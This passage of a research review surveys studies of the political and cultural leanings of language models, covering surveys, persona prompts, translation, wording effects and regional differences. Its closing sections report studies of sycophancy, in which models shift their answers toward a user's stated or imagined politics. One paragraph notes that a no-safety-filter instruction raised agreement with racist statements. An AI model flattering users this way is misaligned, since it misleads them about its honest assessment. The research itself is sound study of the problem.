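Chinese and American models also seem to have similar prosocial priorities in moral dilemmas, though the evidence is thinner. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese and Western models and concluded that both put truth before loyalty, the long term before the short term, and the community before the individual. Its figures on these choices come from an earlier study, *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024).

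Yuan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet write 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. In one, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife and must press him to confess or keep his secret. The researchers put each dilemma to 20 models in four ways, varying the form of the question and the order of the options. They counted a preference only if a model made the same choice all four times, and dropped the models that did so least often.

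The remaining models chose truth over loyalty in 93 per cent of cases, the long term over the short term in 84 per cent, the community over the individual in 72 per cent, and mercy over justice in 68 per cent. Nine of the eleven models were Western and only two, Qwen2-72B and Yi-1.5-34B, were Chinese. The averages could hide a sizeable difference between the groups, and two models are too few to represent a country's industry. The models also weren't compared with people, so the results don't show whether models choose the community more often than people do.

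Liu and colleagues overstate the agreement in one place. They describe the choice between individual and community as the most rigid of the four, but Yuan and colleagues found it among the most changeable. When a prompt spelled out the consequences of each action, only the choice between justice and mercy varied more. Qwen2-72B behaved much like large American models in this test. Like Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it abandoned its original choice in 9 to 10 per cent of dilemmas when the prompt attached bad consequences to that choice and good ones to the alternative.

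Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's basic values. Each item describes a person, for example someone who wants to help the people around him, and the respondent rates their likeness to that person from 1 to 6. All three models gave high ratings to self-transcendence, or concern for others. The odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as high for self-transcendence as for openness to change. Segerer had expected DeepSeek to rate self-transcendence higher than the other two models did, because of the influence of a collectivist culture, but found no reliable difference.

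DeepSeek did give lower ratings to self-enhancement, the desire for power and achievement. Segerer links this to Chinese collectivism, but DeepSeek and Gemini may have differed over how an AI should answer a question about ambition rather than over the value of ambition. Asked about a person who wants to impress others, DeepSeek replied that an AI has no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also disclaimed any such desire, but chose "a little like me" because, it said, its developers evaluate its performance. The estimate is also very imprecise (−2.08, with an interval from −5.28 to −0.10), and results from one Chinese model can't show whether the difference reflects the country or the company's style.

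Results also depend on which Chinese model researchers test. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared models with Geert Hofstede's ratings of national cultures, prompting each model in its home country's main language. Qwen closely matched the Chinese ratings on every dimension. But DeepSeek's score for power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, was low and close to those of the American models. Qwen's result is an exception to the pattern Haslett and colleagues found, although the Chinese prompts may have contributed to it.

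### What models write about political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case that a model's origin matters. The study had models describe 3,991 politically relevant people, mostly politicians, soldiers and activists, selected from a database of Wikipedia biographies. It did not ask the models any questions about values.

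The researchers first asked a model to describe someone, such as Edward Snowden, without hinting that they were interested in its opinion. In a new conversation, the same model read the description and rated what its writer probably thought of that person, from very negative to very positive. The researchers labelled each person with the causes that person supported or opposed, such as equality, the European Union or the Chinese state, and averaged the ratings for each of the 61 labels.

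Descriptions can reveal differences that a value survey misses. Two models might both rate corporal punishment as never justifiable, but one might introduce a Hong Kong politician as a campaigner for democracy and the other as a fugitive from the police. Both descriptions could be accurate and still show a leaning through the facts they put first. The WVS items in Haslett and colleagues' study also name no country, party or leader, so they leave out the subjects a government is most likely to care about when a model writes about them.

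In the first version of the study, from October 2024, Buyl and colleagues covered 17 models, none of them Russian, and prompted them only in English and Chinese. The January 2025 revision covers 19 models, including three from Russia, and uses all six official languages of the United Nations. Buyl and colleagues also softened their conclusion. They first wrote that a model's stance "often" reflects its creators' worldview, but in the revision they wrote that it appears to do so. The journal version, published in January 2026, covers the same number of models and people as the revision.

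In the revised version, models from Western countries were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups, multiculturalism and human rights. Models from Arabic-speaking countries were relatively unfavourable to the same people, and differed more from the other groups than those groups did from one another. Chinese models were especially critical of opponents of the Chinese state. When Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English, the American models were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

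That last comparison changes both the language and the model's origin, so it can't show how much each contributes. Language alone has an effect, since *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models answered more positively about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. The regional averages also mix language with origin, though to a lesser extent, because Buyl and colleagues prompted each model only in the languages it supports. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences could come from how generously each model rates.

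The results are compatible with those of Haslett and colleagues because the two studies use different reference points. Buyl and colleagues subtracted the overall average for each label, so their regional scores show only how models differ from one another. A Chinese model could be less favourable to equality campaigners than an American one even if both are more favourable than most people in China. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said in an interview for Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", but could matter because so many people will use the models.

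Models from different companies in the same country also differed. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those who supported national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model to those associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu built its model for the domestic market, while Alibaba wanted Qwen to do well internationally.

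### Subjects on which governments have a stake

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors than other models. These differences were larger than those between asking in Chinese and asking in English. They shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology was not the main cause, but Pan and Xu caution that their design can't prove that regulation caused the pattern.

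A model's origin may also affect which side it takes in an international dispute. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven small models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a conflict, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft. They tested each model before and after post-training. In six of the seven, post-training moved the answers towards the developer's side, which for the three Western models meant away from China. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

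However, only one of the four Chinese models, Qwen, ended up clearly favouring China. The other three finished close to neutral or slightly against it. Chance could also easily produce a result of six out of seven, although a test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger support (p = 0.032).

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models on a different task, found no detectable difference between American and Chinese models in which nationalities they favoured. It sent 12 models from each country requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else, and varied the nationalities of the user and the other party. Models from both countries were somewhat readier to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, though the refusal rates for the two kinds of request differed by less than two percentage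 points.

Martorell and colleagues also found that all 24 models, regardless of where they were built, refused most often when the user wanted to take power from someone (23.6 per cent on average), less often when the user wanted someone to lose power but would not gain any themselves (14.5 per cent), and least often when nobody would lose power (3.1 per cent). This is closer to a prosocial leaning than a progressive one, since the refusals protected whoever stood to lose power, whatever that person's politics.

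A model's country of origin therefore matters most on questions about that country's own government, its opponents or its rivals. Chinese and American models mostly lean the same way on sexuality, harm to others and another country's domestic policy, and the progressive leaning is not confined to models from American companies. It is less certain whether that leaning extends much beyond the two countries. Models from Arabic-speaking countries differed most from the others in Buyl and colleagues' study, and Haslett, Yuan and Segerer tested none of them.

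## Asking in another language or for another country's view

Many of the results so far come from prompts that were in English or named no country. But a user in Cairo may write in Arabic or ask how Egyptians see an issue. If the progressive leaning disappeared in either case, it would depend more on how the prompts were written than on the models themselves.

Researchers ask a model for another culture's view either by translating the question, which only hints at a culture, or by naming the country, for instance by asking for a Turkish person's answer. Haslett and colleagues tried both methods for China and the United States and found small effects of about equal size. Studies with more countries have mostly found that naming the country works better, though neither method removes the leaning.

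### Naming a country

In an influential early test, Tao and colleagues gave five OpenAI models, released between May 2020 and May 2024, the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. When the prompt named no country, all five landed on the self-expression side, nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They differed more on the traditional–secular axis, where GPT-4o was fairly secular and GPT-4 Turbo more traditional. The models therefore shared a leaning towards social tolerance but not towards secular values.

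The researchers then gave each model a persona from each of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o's average distance from the people of the named country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, while GPT-3's fell much less, from 2.39 to 2.11. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance dropped from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model could come close to a conservative society's position when prompted to. But for 29 per cent of countries, naming the country either didn't improve the match or made it worse. For Finland, GPT-4o's distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

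In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), Eren, Cook and colleagues repeated the test with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models' default answers also clustered on the self-expression side. The researchers compared a plain sentence ("You are a citizen of" the country) with instructions that software had optimised. A second language model proposes many wordings, and the software measures how close each one brings the answers to real countries' positions on the map and keeps the best. The researchers optimised the instructions on 80 per cent of the countries and tested them on the rest, rotating the groups so that every country was tested.

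The table shows average distances, using the optimiser that did best for most of the models:

| Model | No country | Plain sentence | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The plain sentence helped all five models, and optimising the wording helped four of them more. The exception was Llama 3.3, which did better with the plain sentence. The gains also depended on which model proposed the wordings. When a very small model proposed them, the same optimiser left Gemma 3 at 2.18, further away than the plain sentence did.

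A default prompt gives each model a single point on the map, and no single point can be close to both Sweden and Jordan, so part of the distance in the "no country" column is unrelated to Western values. The location of the points and the uneven effect of the optimised instructions are better evidence of a Western default. For GPT-OSS 120B, the instructions cut the distance by 0.14 for the United States and by 4.29 for Jordan.

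A small distance doesn't guarantee the right answers either. The map reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so different sets of answers can land on the same point. A model could overstate a country's national pride, understate its respect for authority and still land on the correct point. The optimiser doesn't penalise errors that cancel out in this way, because it only measures distance on the map.

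### Translating the question

Both of these studies used only English. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) separated the effect of language from that of the named culture. It tested ten models from American, French and Chinese companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. The 63 items came from the WVS and from Hofstede's questionnaire on national cultures.

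The study paired each of eleven countries or regions with one language: Brazil, China, Egypt (with other Arab countries), Germany, India, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Native speakers checked and corrected the translations. The researchers ran every prompt 12 times, varying the system prompt and the randomness, and collected 332,640 answers.

The researchers compared three kinds of prompt. Two were in the local language, one asking for the perspective of "a human" and the other for that of, say, a Turkish person. The third asked for the Turkish person's perspective in English. They also tried prompts that named no perspective, but the models then switched between answering as a person and as an AI. Asked about the importance of leisure, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", with the explanation that an AI needs no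 leisure time. The researchers left the answers to these prompts out of their main analysis, so its results don't cover a true default prompt.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn measured the match with real people in two ways. For each question, they checked whether a model's answers rose and fell across the eleven countries as people's answers do. Then, for each country, they checked whether the model's high and low answers fell on the same questions as people's. Both measures are correlations:

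| Prompt | Across countries, WVS | Across countries, Hofstede | Across questions, WVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Local language, named culture | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| English, named culture | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Naming the culture in English did about as well as, or better than, naming it in the local language. Translation alone did worst on every measure. It changed the answers roughly as much as naming a culture did, but the changes often had little relation to the views of people who speak the language. On average, prompts in the other languages matched Russians' answers better than prompts in Russian did.

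This helps make sense of the political test by Löhr and colleagues, in which translating the questionnaire usually shifted a model's answers more than naming a language group did. A large shift isn't necessarily towards the views of the right population. However, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn note that an earlier study of ChatGPT found local-language prompts more effective than English ones.

### The pull back to four countries

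The average match across questions does not show the large differences between countries. When the prompt was in English and named the culture, the models' answers correlated at 0.92 with those of Dutch people and 0.87 with those of Americans, but at only 0.32 with those of Turks and 0.20 with those of Indians.

Whichever country the prompt named, the answers tended to resemble those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Averaged over all the English prompts that named a culture, correlations with these four populations ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, while none of the other seven exceeded 0.39. In the starkest case, answers "from the perspective of an Indian person" correlated at 0.72 with Americans' answers, far more strongly than with Indians' answers. Asking for an Arab person's perspective produced a closer match to Indians' answers (0.57) than asking for an Indian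 person's did.

Only the Arab prompts moved the models clearly away from the four countries. Those answers matched Egyptians only moderately (0.48), and matched Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) better. They may have reflected a general idea of a religious, conservative society more than anything specific to Egypt. Some answers were plainly stereotyped. Answering as a Dutch person, Gemini described its ideal job as leading cycling tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields, while Llama opened several of its Russian answers with "Comrade".

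The list of four depends partly on which countries were in the study. Real people in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States answer the survey very similarly, and people in Japan answer it fairly similarly too, so a model that resembles one of these populations will resemble them all. This probably explains why Japan is on the list. All ten models, including the Chinese ones, leaned the same way.

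### Where the answers are progressive

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn describe the models as fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, but average answers fell near the midpoint on only 23 of the 63 items.

The models' answers to economic questions were among their most neutral. On five of these questions, including whether incomes should be more equal and whether the state should own more of industry, the average model answer was within one point of the average human answer on a ten-point scale. The models' economic scores on the PCT were much further left, which may be partly because the PCT has no middle option and these questions do. On a sixth, two-choice question, 98 per cent of model answers put protecting the environment ahead of economic growth and jobs, while most people in Egypt, Japan, Russia and the United States chose the economy.

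The models also took sides on tolerance and sexuality. The next table shows how justifiable people and models found ten actions, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), averaged over the countries and, for the models, over all three kinds of prompt:

| Action | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 4.64 | 8.71 |
| Abortion | 3.88 | 5.59 |
| Casual sex | 3.86 | 5.47 |
| Euthanasia | 4.38 | 5.67 |
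| Prostitution | 3.19 | 4.29 |
| Sex before marriage | 5.35 | 6.28 |
| Divorce | 5.56 | 6.43 |
| Avoiding a fare on public transport | 2.45 | 2.15 |
| Suicide | 2.60 | 2.26 |
| Parents beating children | 2.58 | 1.40 |

The models were more permissive than people about private life, apart from suicide, and stricter about cheating the public and hurting a child. This pattern fits a morality centred on harm and fairness better than it fits general permissiveness, although a single question about fare-dodging is weak evidence on civic wrongs.

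On divorce, abortion, euthanasia and sex before marriage, the models' answers were more liberal than people's in the conservative countries and less liberal than people's in the most liberal one. They rated abortion at 4.73 for Egypt, where people rated it 2.06, and at 6.59 for the Netherlands, where people rated it 7.64. On most of the ten actions, the models' averages covered a range two to four times narrower than people's. Much of the models' apparent liberalism on those four issues therefore comes from giving moderately liberal answers for every country, in a sample where most populations are more conservative than that.

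The models rated homosexuality as more justifiable than people did in every country with survey data, including the Netherlands (9.98 for the models and 9.03 for people), the United States (9.93 and 6.50) and Iran (7.75 and 1.60). Some models never rated it below 5, whatever country the prompt named. Beating children was the only other item on which the models differed from people in the same direction in every country, and they found it less justifiable than people did.

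The models' answers about casual sex, sex before marriage and the importance of religion closely followed the real differences between countries. The countries differ widely on these subjects, which makes the pattern easier to reproduce. The models did worst on attitudes to science and the importance of politics, where their answers often ran opposite to the pattern among people.

Another question asked which qualities children should learn at home, with up to five choices from a list of eleven. Models chose tolerance and respect for others in 92 per cent of answers, compared with 64 per cent of people. They seldom chose religious faith (5 per cent against 28) or obedience (6 against 24). They chose independence (71 against 47) and unselfishness (44 against 28) more often than people did.

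### Individualist advice

Individualism and concern for others can go together. Individualism puts a person's own choices and goals ahead of duties to family, community or authority, while collectivism puts those duties first. Staying at home to look after ageing parents out of duty is prosocial for a collectivist reason, but reporting a relative for harming strangers is also prosocial, even though it goes against the family's wishes.

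Individualism isn't progressive by definition either. A campaigner for same-sex marriage and an opponent of income tax can both appeal to individual choice, and a progressive cause can put the group first, as a trade union asks its members to do. Individualist and progressive positions agree on some questions, such as whether a wife should give up her job because her husband expects it.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested models for individualism by asking them for advice instead of giving them survey questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten personal dilemmas, each ending "What should I do?" In one, an eldest child whose parents need support has a job offer abroad. In others, a family presses for an arranged marriage or objects to therapy.

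For each of nine countries, the models received every dilemma in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The American baseline was English without that sentence. The models gave 840 responses in all. Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata subtracted a benchmark for each country based on answers to the World Values Survey.

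On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. Among countries, the gap was largest for Nigeria, at +1.85, and was +0.82 for India. Japan had the only negative gap, −0.43, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded.

The benchmarks are too doubtful for us to take these gaps at face value. The study's "authority" benchmark uses WVS question 71, but *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) lists that question as being about confidence in the government. The study's "divorce" benchmark uses question 45, but the same paper lists the divorce question as number 185.

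Japan's benchmark is also at the maximum of 5 for four of the ten dilemmas, so the advice could not score above it on those. The negative gap persisted when Jeripity Venkata removed the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, but two of the remaining seven still had a benchmark of 5. Jeripity Venkata also describes the gap as largest for Nigeria and India, but the published scores and benchmarks imply larger gaps for Russia and China (about 1.2 each) and Brazil (0.9) than for India.

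The advice scores don't depend on the benchmarks. They averaged 4.23 for English prompts that didn't name a country, 3.94 for prompts in the local language, 3.71 for English prompts that named the country, and 3.74 for local-language prompts that named it. As in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study, naming the country had more effect than translating the prompt, and doing both had no more effect than naming the country alone.

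Average scores by country ranged from about 3.0 (balanced) for India to 4.2 for Germany and the United States. Japanese users received less individualist advice (3.7) than German users, so the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded, whether or not the survey supports that. Some of these differences could come from the judges, because the scoring prompt included the user's country.

Language had small and inconsistent effects once the country was known. Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was slightly more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not differ significantly.

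The largest gaps were in the dilemmas about a wife's career (+1.85), an arranged marriage (+1.78) and an unhappy marriage (+1.44). These are the topics on which individualist advice is also socially liberal. When a user wanted to challenge a manager's bad decision, the advice was slightly more deferential than the benchmark (−0.26). The gaps by topic depend on the same doubtful benchmarks, but they suggest that the models favour autonomy more in private life than at work. If so, the audit is better evidence of liberal views about marriage and gender than of general individualism, and it is hardly evidence about prosocial conduct.

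### Describing values instead of naming a country

Naming a country in a prompt has only a weak effect if the model has learned little about the people who live there. Abels and colleagues first confirmed the problem with a newer model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. When the model was asked to answer as a typical person, its answers placed it among the Catholic European countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Naming another country moved its answers toward that country's real position, but consistently not far enough.

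They then replaced the country's name with a description of what particular people value. To simulate Moldova, for example, they sampled Moldovan respondents from the WVS and took each person's answers to the ten questions behind the map. A language model turned each answer into a short sentence beginning with "You", and each person's sentences formed a persona. The tested model answered other survey questions as each persona, and the researchers averaged the results to predict the country's answer.

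The study covered 12 models and ten countries: nine at the outer edges of the map, plus the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, the value-based personas predicted average answers more accurately than the country's name alone did. The improvement was largest for countries that the models had handled badly, such as Ghana. Personas based on traits such as age and education did less well, as did giving the model a respondent's survey answers directly as worked examples instead of turning them into sentences.

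Adding nationality to a value-based persona made only a modest difference. This suggests that the models can produce non-Western answers when a prompt spells out the values, and that much of the difficulty is in inferring those values from a country's name. But the comparison with country prompts is uneven because only the personas contain real survey data from the country. Some of the test questions, such as those on religion and divorce, are also closely related to the ones used to build the personas.

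Models readily infer the rest of a person's politics from one opinion. Abels and colleagues got better predictions when they had the sentences worded to discourage such inferences, for example that someone who disapproves of homosexuality must be conservative about everything else.

Even with value-based personas, the models' answers varied much less than real people's. Making a model's choices more random spreads its answers out, but also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. The researchers therefore used a correction that increases the spread while keeping the average fixed. This brought the variety of answers much closer to that of real populations, but did not correct any error in the average.

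## Changing the wording, the asker and the model's role

Few users ask a chatbot political questions in the neutral wording of a survey. They use their own side's vocabulary, mention who they are, or want the model to advise them or act for them. If such changes removed the progressive leaning, the leaning would be due more to the questionnaires than to the models. The experiments on these changes cover opinions and values, not helping or sharing, so they are evidence only about the progressive leaning.

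### Rewording the question

*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) traces concern about wording to three papers from 2024. Ceron and colleagues reworded statements from voting advice applications. Larger models held their positions better than smaller ones, but all were sensitive to the edits, especially those that reversed a statement's meaning. Haller and colleagues reworded statements from the Political Compass Test (PCT), and some of the changes turned agreement into disagreement. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, by Röttger and colleagues, showed that answers also depend on how the prompt tells a model to keep to the permitted options. These results cast doubt on the many early PCT scores that came from a single prompt.

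Later tests suggest that neutral rewording affects individual answers more than the overall pattern. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to the official PCT statements with their answers to paraphrases. Across the 62 statements, the two sets correlated at 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French. An individual model's score on one axis could still change substantially, because a shift that affects all the answers alike doesn't lower the correlation. When Chen and colleagues reworded their instruction to vote on parliamentary motions, smaller models occasionally switched between for and against, but the models still agreed most with the same parties.

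Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, looked at individual positions instead of totals. They asked nine models about 24 issues, wording each question three ways. In 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, at least one wording produced the opposite answer. They then tried four larger changes: adding an argument against the model's position, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question, and translating it. In 118 of the 216, none of these changed the model's position.

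Adding an opposing argument to the prompt changed 45 positions, more than any other variation. For example, GPT-5 answered that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring, but denied it when the prompt included a brief counterargument. Grok-3-mini changed position on 5 of the 24 issues and Mistral-7B on 19.

Most of these issues are about territory or human rights in particular countries, so they are a weak test of left-wing leaning. The closest to a left–right question is whether American foreign policy is imperialist. All nine models answered that it is, and only Mistral-7B's answer varied between the three wordings. But seven of the nine changed position under at least one of the larger changes.

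The evidence is mixed on whether newer and larger models are more consistent. In Alali and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and GPT-5 changed position less often than OpenAI's smaller models. However, *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared different sizes of Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen, and found that consistency across prompts improved with size only for DeepSeek.

A user's choice of words, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants", can hint at their politics. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues tested such pairs on ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, with topics from American, British and Australian politics. Swapping one side's vocabulary for the other's moved answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, towards the side whose words the prompt used. Slanted premises had a larger effect. Answers differed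 by an average of 1.14 points depending on which side's premise the prompt used, for example whether a question about immigration first mentioned pressure on public services or economic growth.

Changing only the vocabulary reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 per cent.

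Compared with the neutral survey questions, the slanted prompts also moved answers further towards the liberal side (0.74 points) than towards the conservative side (0.23). This could mean the models follow liberal cues more readily. But the neutral questions differed from the slanted prompts in more than their slant, so some of the difference may come from their content.

### Three hundred versions of one test

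Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured how much a researcher's choices can change a PCT score. They tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3 (4 to 32 billion), all open-weight models. They gave each model 300 versions of the test, varying the language (14 in all), the instructions, the introduction, the order of the options and their labels, such as letters or numbers. These versions were a sample of the possible combinations, chosen to cover each choice evenly. Running every model at three levels of numerical precision made little difference.

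The researchers calculated each model's average score from the probabilities it assigned to the four options, rather than having it pick an answer. This required the PCT's unpublished scoring weights, which they recovered by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. A formula fitted to 322 of these predicted the scores of the other 50 almost exactly, with a typical error of 0.003 points. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about limiting monopolies, affects neither.

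The order of the options can affect a model's score. With "strongly disagree" listed first, a model that always chose the first option would score 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 on the social axis, which is strongly authoritarian, regardless of what the statements were. The researchers reversed the options and their labels in equal shares of the versions, so that always choosing the first option would average out to zero on both axes.

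Averaged over all the versions, the larger models were still in the libertarian-left quadrant. The smaller ones were closer to the centre, but this isn't evidence of moderate views, because random answers would also average out there. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, gave left-leaning answers exactly as often as chance would produce. Consistency rose with size in both families. Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer was left-leaning on 71 per cent of the economic statements and libertarian on 70 per cent of the social ones. The figures for Qwen 3 32B were 67 and 69 per cent. Even these models therefore gave a right-wing or authoritarian answer to about three statements in ten.

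The choice of language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. Instructions and answer labels also had measurable effects. These shifts are too small to move a model with a clear leaning into another quadrant, but large enough to reorder models that score close together. In Rozado's comparison of 24 chat models, the standard deviation between models was only about 1.7 points.

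An introduction telling the model to accept each statement's premise without applying a safety filter had a much larger effect. In English tests where the models wrote out an answer first, it moved every variant towards the authoritarian end, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Agreement rose sharply with both a statement of racial superiority and astrology, so the instruction seems to have made the models more willing to agree with statements regardless of their politics.

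The multiple-choice format does not seem to produce the leaning. When the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, their scores moved 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points further in the libertarian direction, although chance could explain both differences. The shifts were larger in Qwen's reasoning mode, in which the model works through the question before answering, at 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompts per model matched closely enough for these comparisons. All eight models are also small compared with the leading chatbots, so the study is better evidence of how fragile a PCT score is than of where current commercial models stand.

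### A conservative asks the question

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's views, whether stated or inferred. Post-training may encourage it, because people who rate answers tend to prefer the ones they agree with. A fully sycophantic model would give liberal answers to liberals and conservative answers to conservatives, so any leaning a researcher measured would depend on the views the model attributed to the researcher.

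Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They first gave each model the PCT, 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz, and more than 1,500 questions from Pew's opinion polls, all without an introduction. They then selected the 500 poll questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans and gave these, the PCT and the quiz to each model under six conditions, which brought the total to 30,990 responses.

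In one condition, the question again had no introduction. In two others, it followed the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" instead. The other three introduced the asker as a university researcher auditing AI, a researcher at the Center for American Progress (a liberal think tank), or a researcher at the Heritage Foundation (a conservative one).

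With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 questions, depending on the model. With the progressive asker, the range rose to 85 to 93 per cent. With the conservative asker, it fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, so all six models were closer to Republicans on most questions. The conservative asker also moved five of the six models to the right of the midpoint on the PCT. GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving only from −1.12 to −0.50 on the scale from −2 to 2. The university auditor changed the share of questions on which answers were closer to Democrats' by no more than 5 percentage points for any model.

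Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual left-wing score is partly sycophancy towards an imagined researcher. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. With no introduction, the models named the answer Democrats favour 75 per cent of the time and the one Republicans favour 11 per cent of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87 per cent of the time for the progressive asker and 19 per cent for the conservative. In a separate test, 94 per cent of the models' descriptions of the unnamed asker mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the default leaning is real, but argue that no prompt gives a neutral measure of it.

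### How much of the default leaning is sycophancy?

The experiment leaves little doubt that a partisan introduction changes the answers, but it is less clear that the models were being sycophantic. A model could take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative Republican's view, in which case it would be following an instruction, much as it does with a persona prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this "almost certainly" accounts for part of the effect. Their Heritage Foundation condition is the better evidence that it isn't the whole explanation, because that introduction contained no such request and still moved the models in the same direction, though less far.

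Other experiments also find that a user's identity is enough to shift a model's answers. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on short news items that contained evidence for both sides. In some runs, the system prompt described the user as belonging to one of nine political groups, such as "Committed Conservatives", but did not tell the model to take that group's side. Three models, two of them among the 13, then scored each comment from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

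All 13 models moved towards the politics that the description implied. The gap between the strongest rightward and leftward shifts ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5. A model could have read the description as an invitation to tailor its comment, so the shifts could reflect obedience rather than flattery.

Models that adapt to a user's identity may not adapt to the user's opinions. Fu and colleagues also gave the models a user's opinion without any identity. The models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76), and Kimi K2.5 even moved away from the opinion. When a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved about 7 points to the right, in line with the label rather than the opinion.

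Among the newer models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested, answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B) on the five-point scale. GPT-6 Luna's gap was 0.68. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

Törnberg and Schimmel also emphasize that, by their measure, the conservative asker moved the models eight times as far as the progressive one. But a model that already leans left has more room to move right. The share of questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' could rise by at most 30 points from its starting level but fall by 70 or more.

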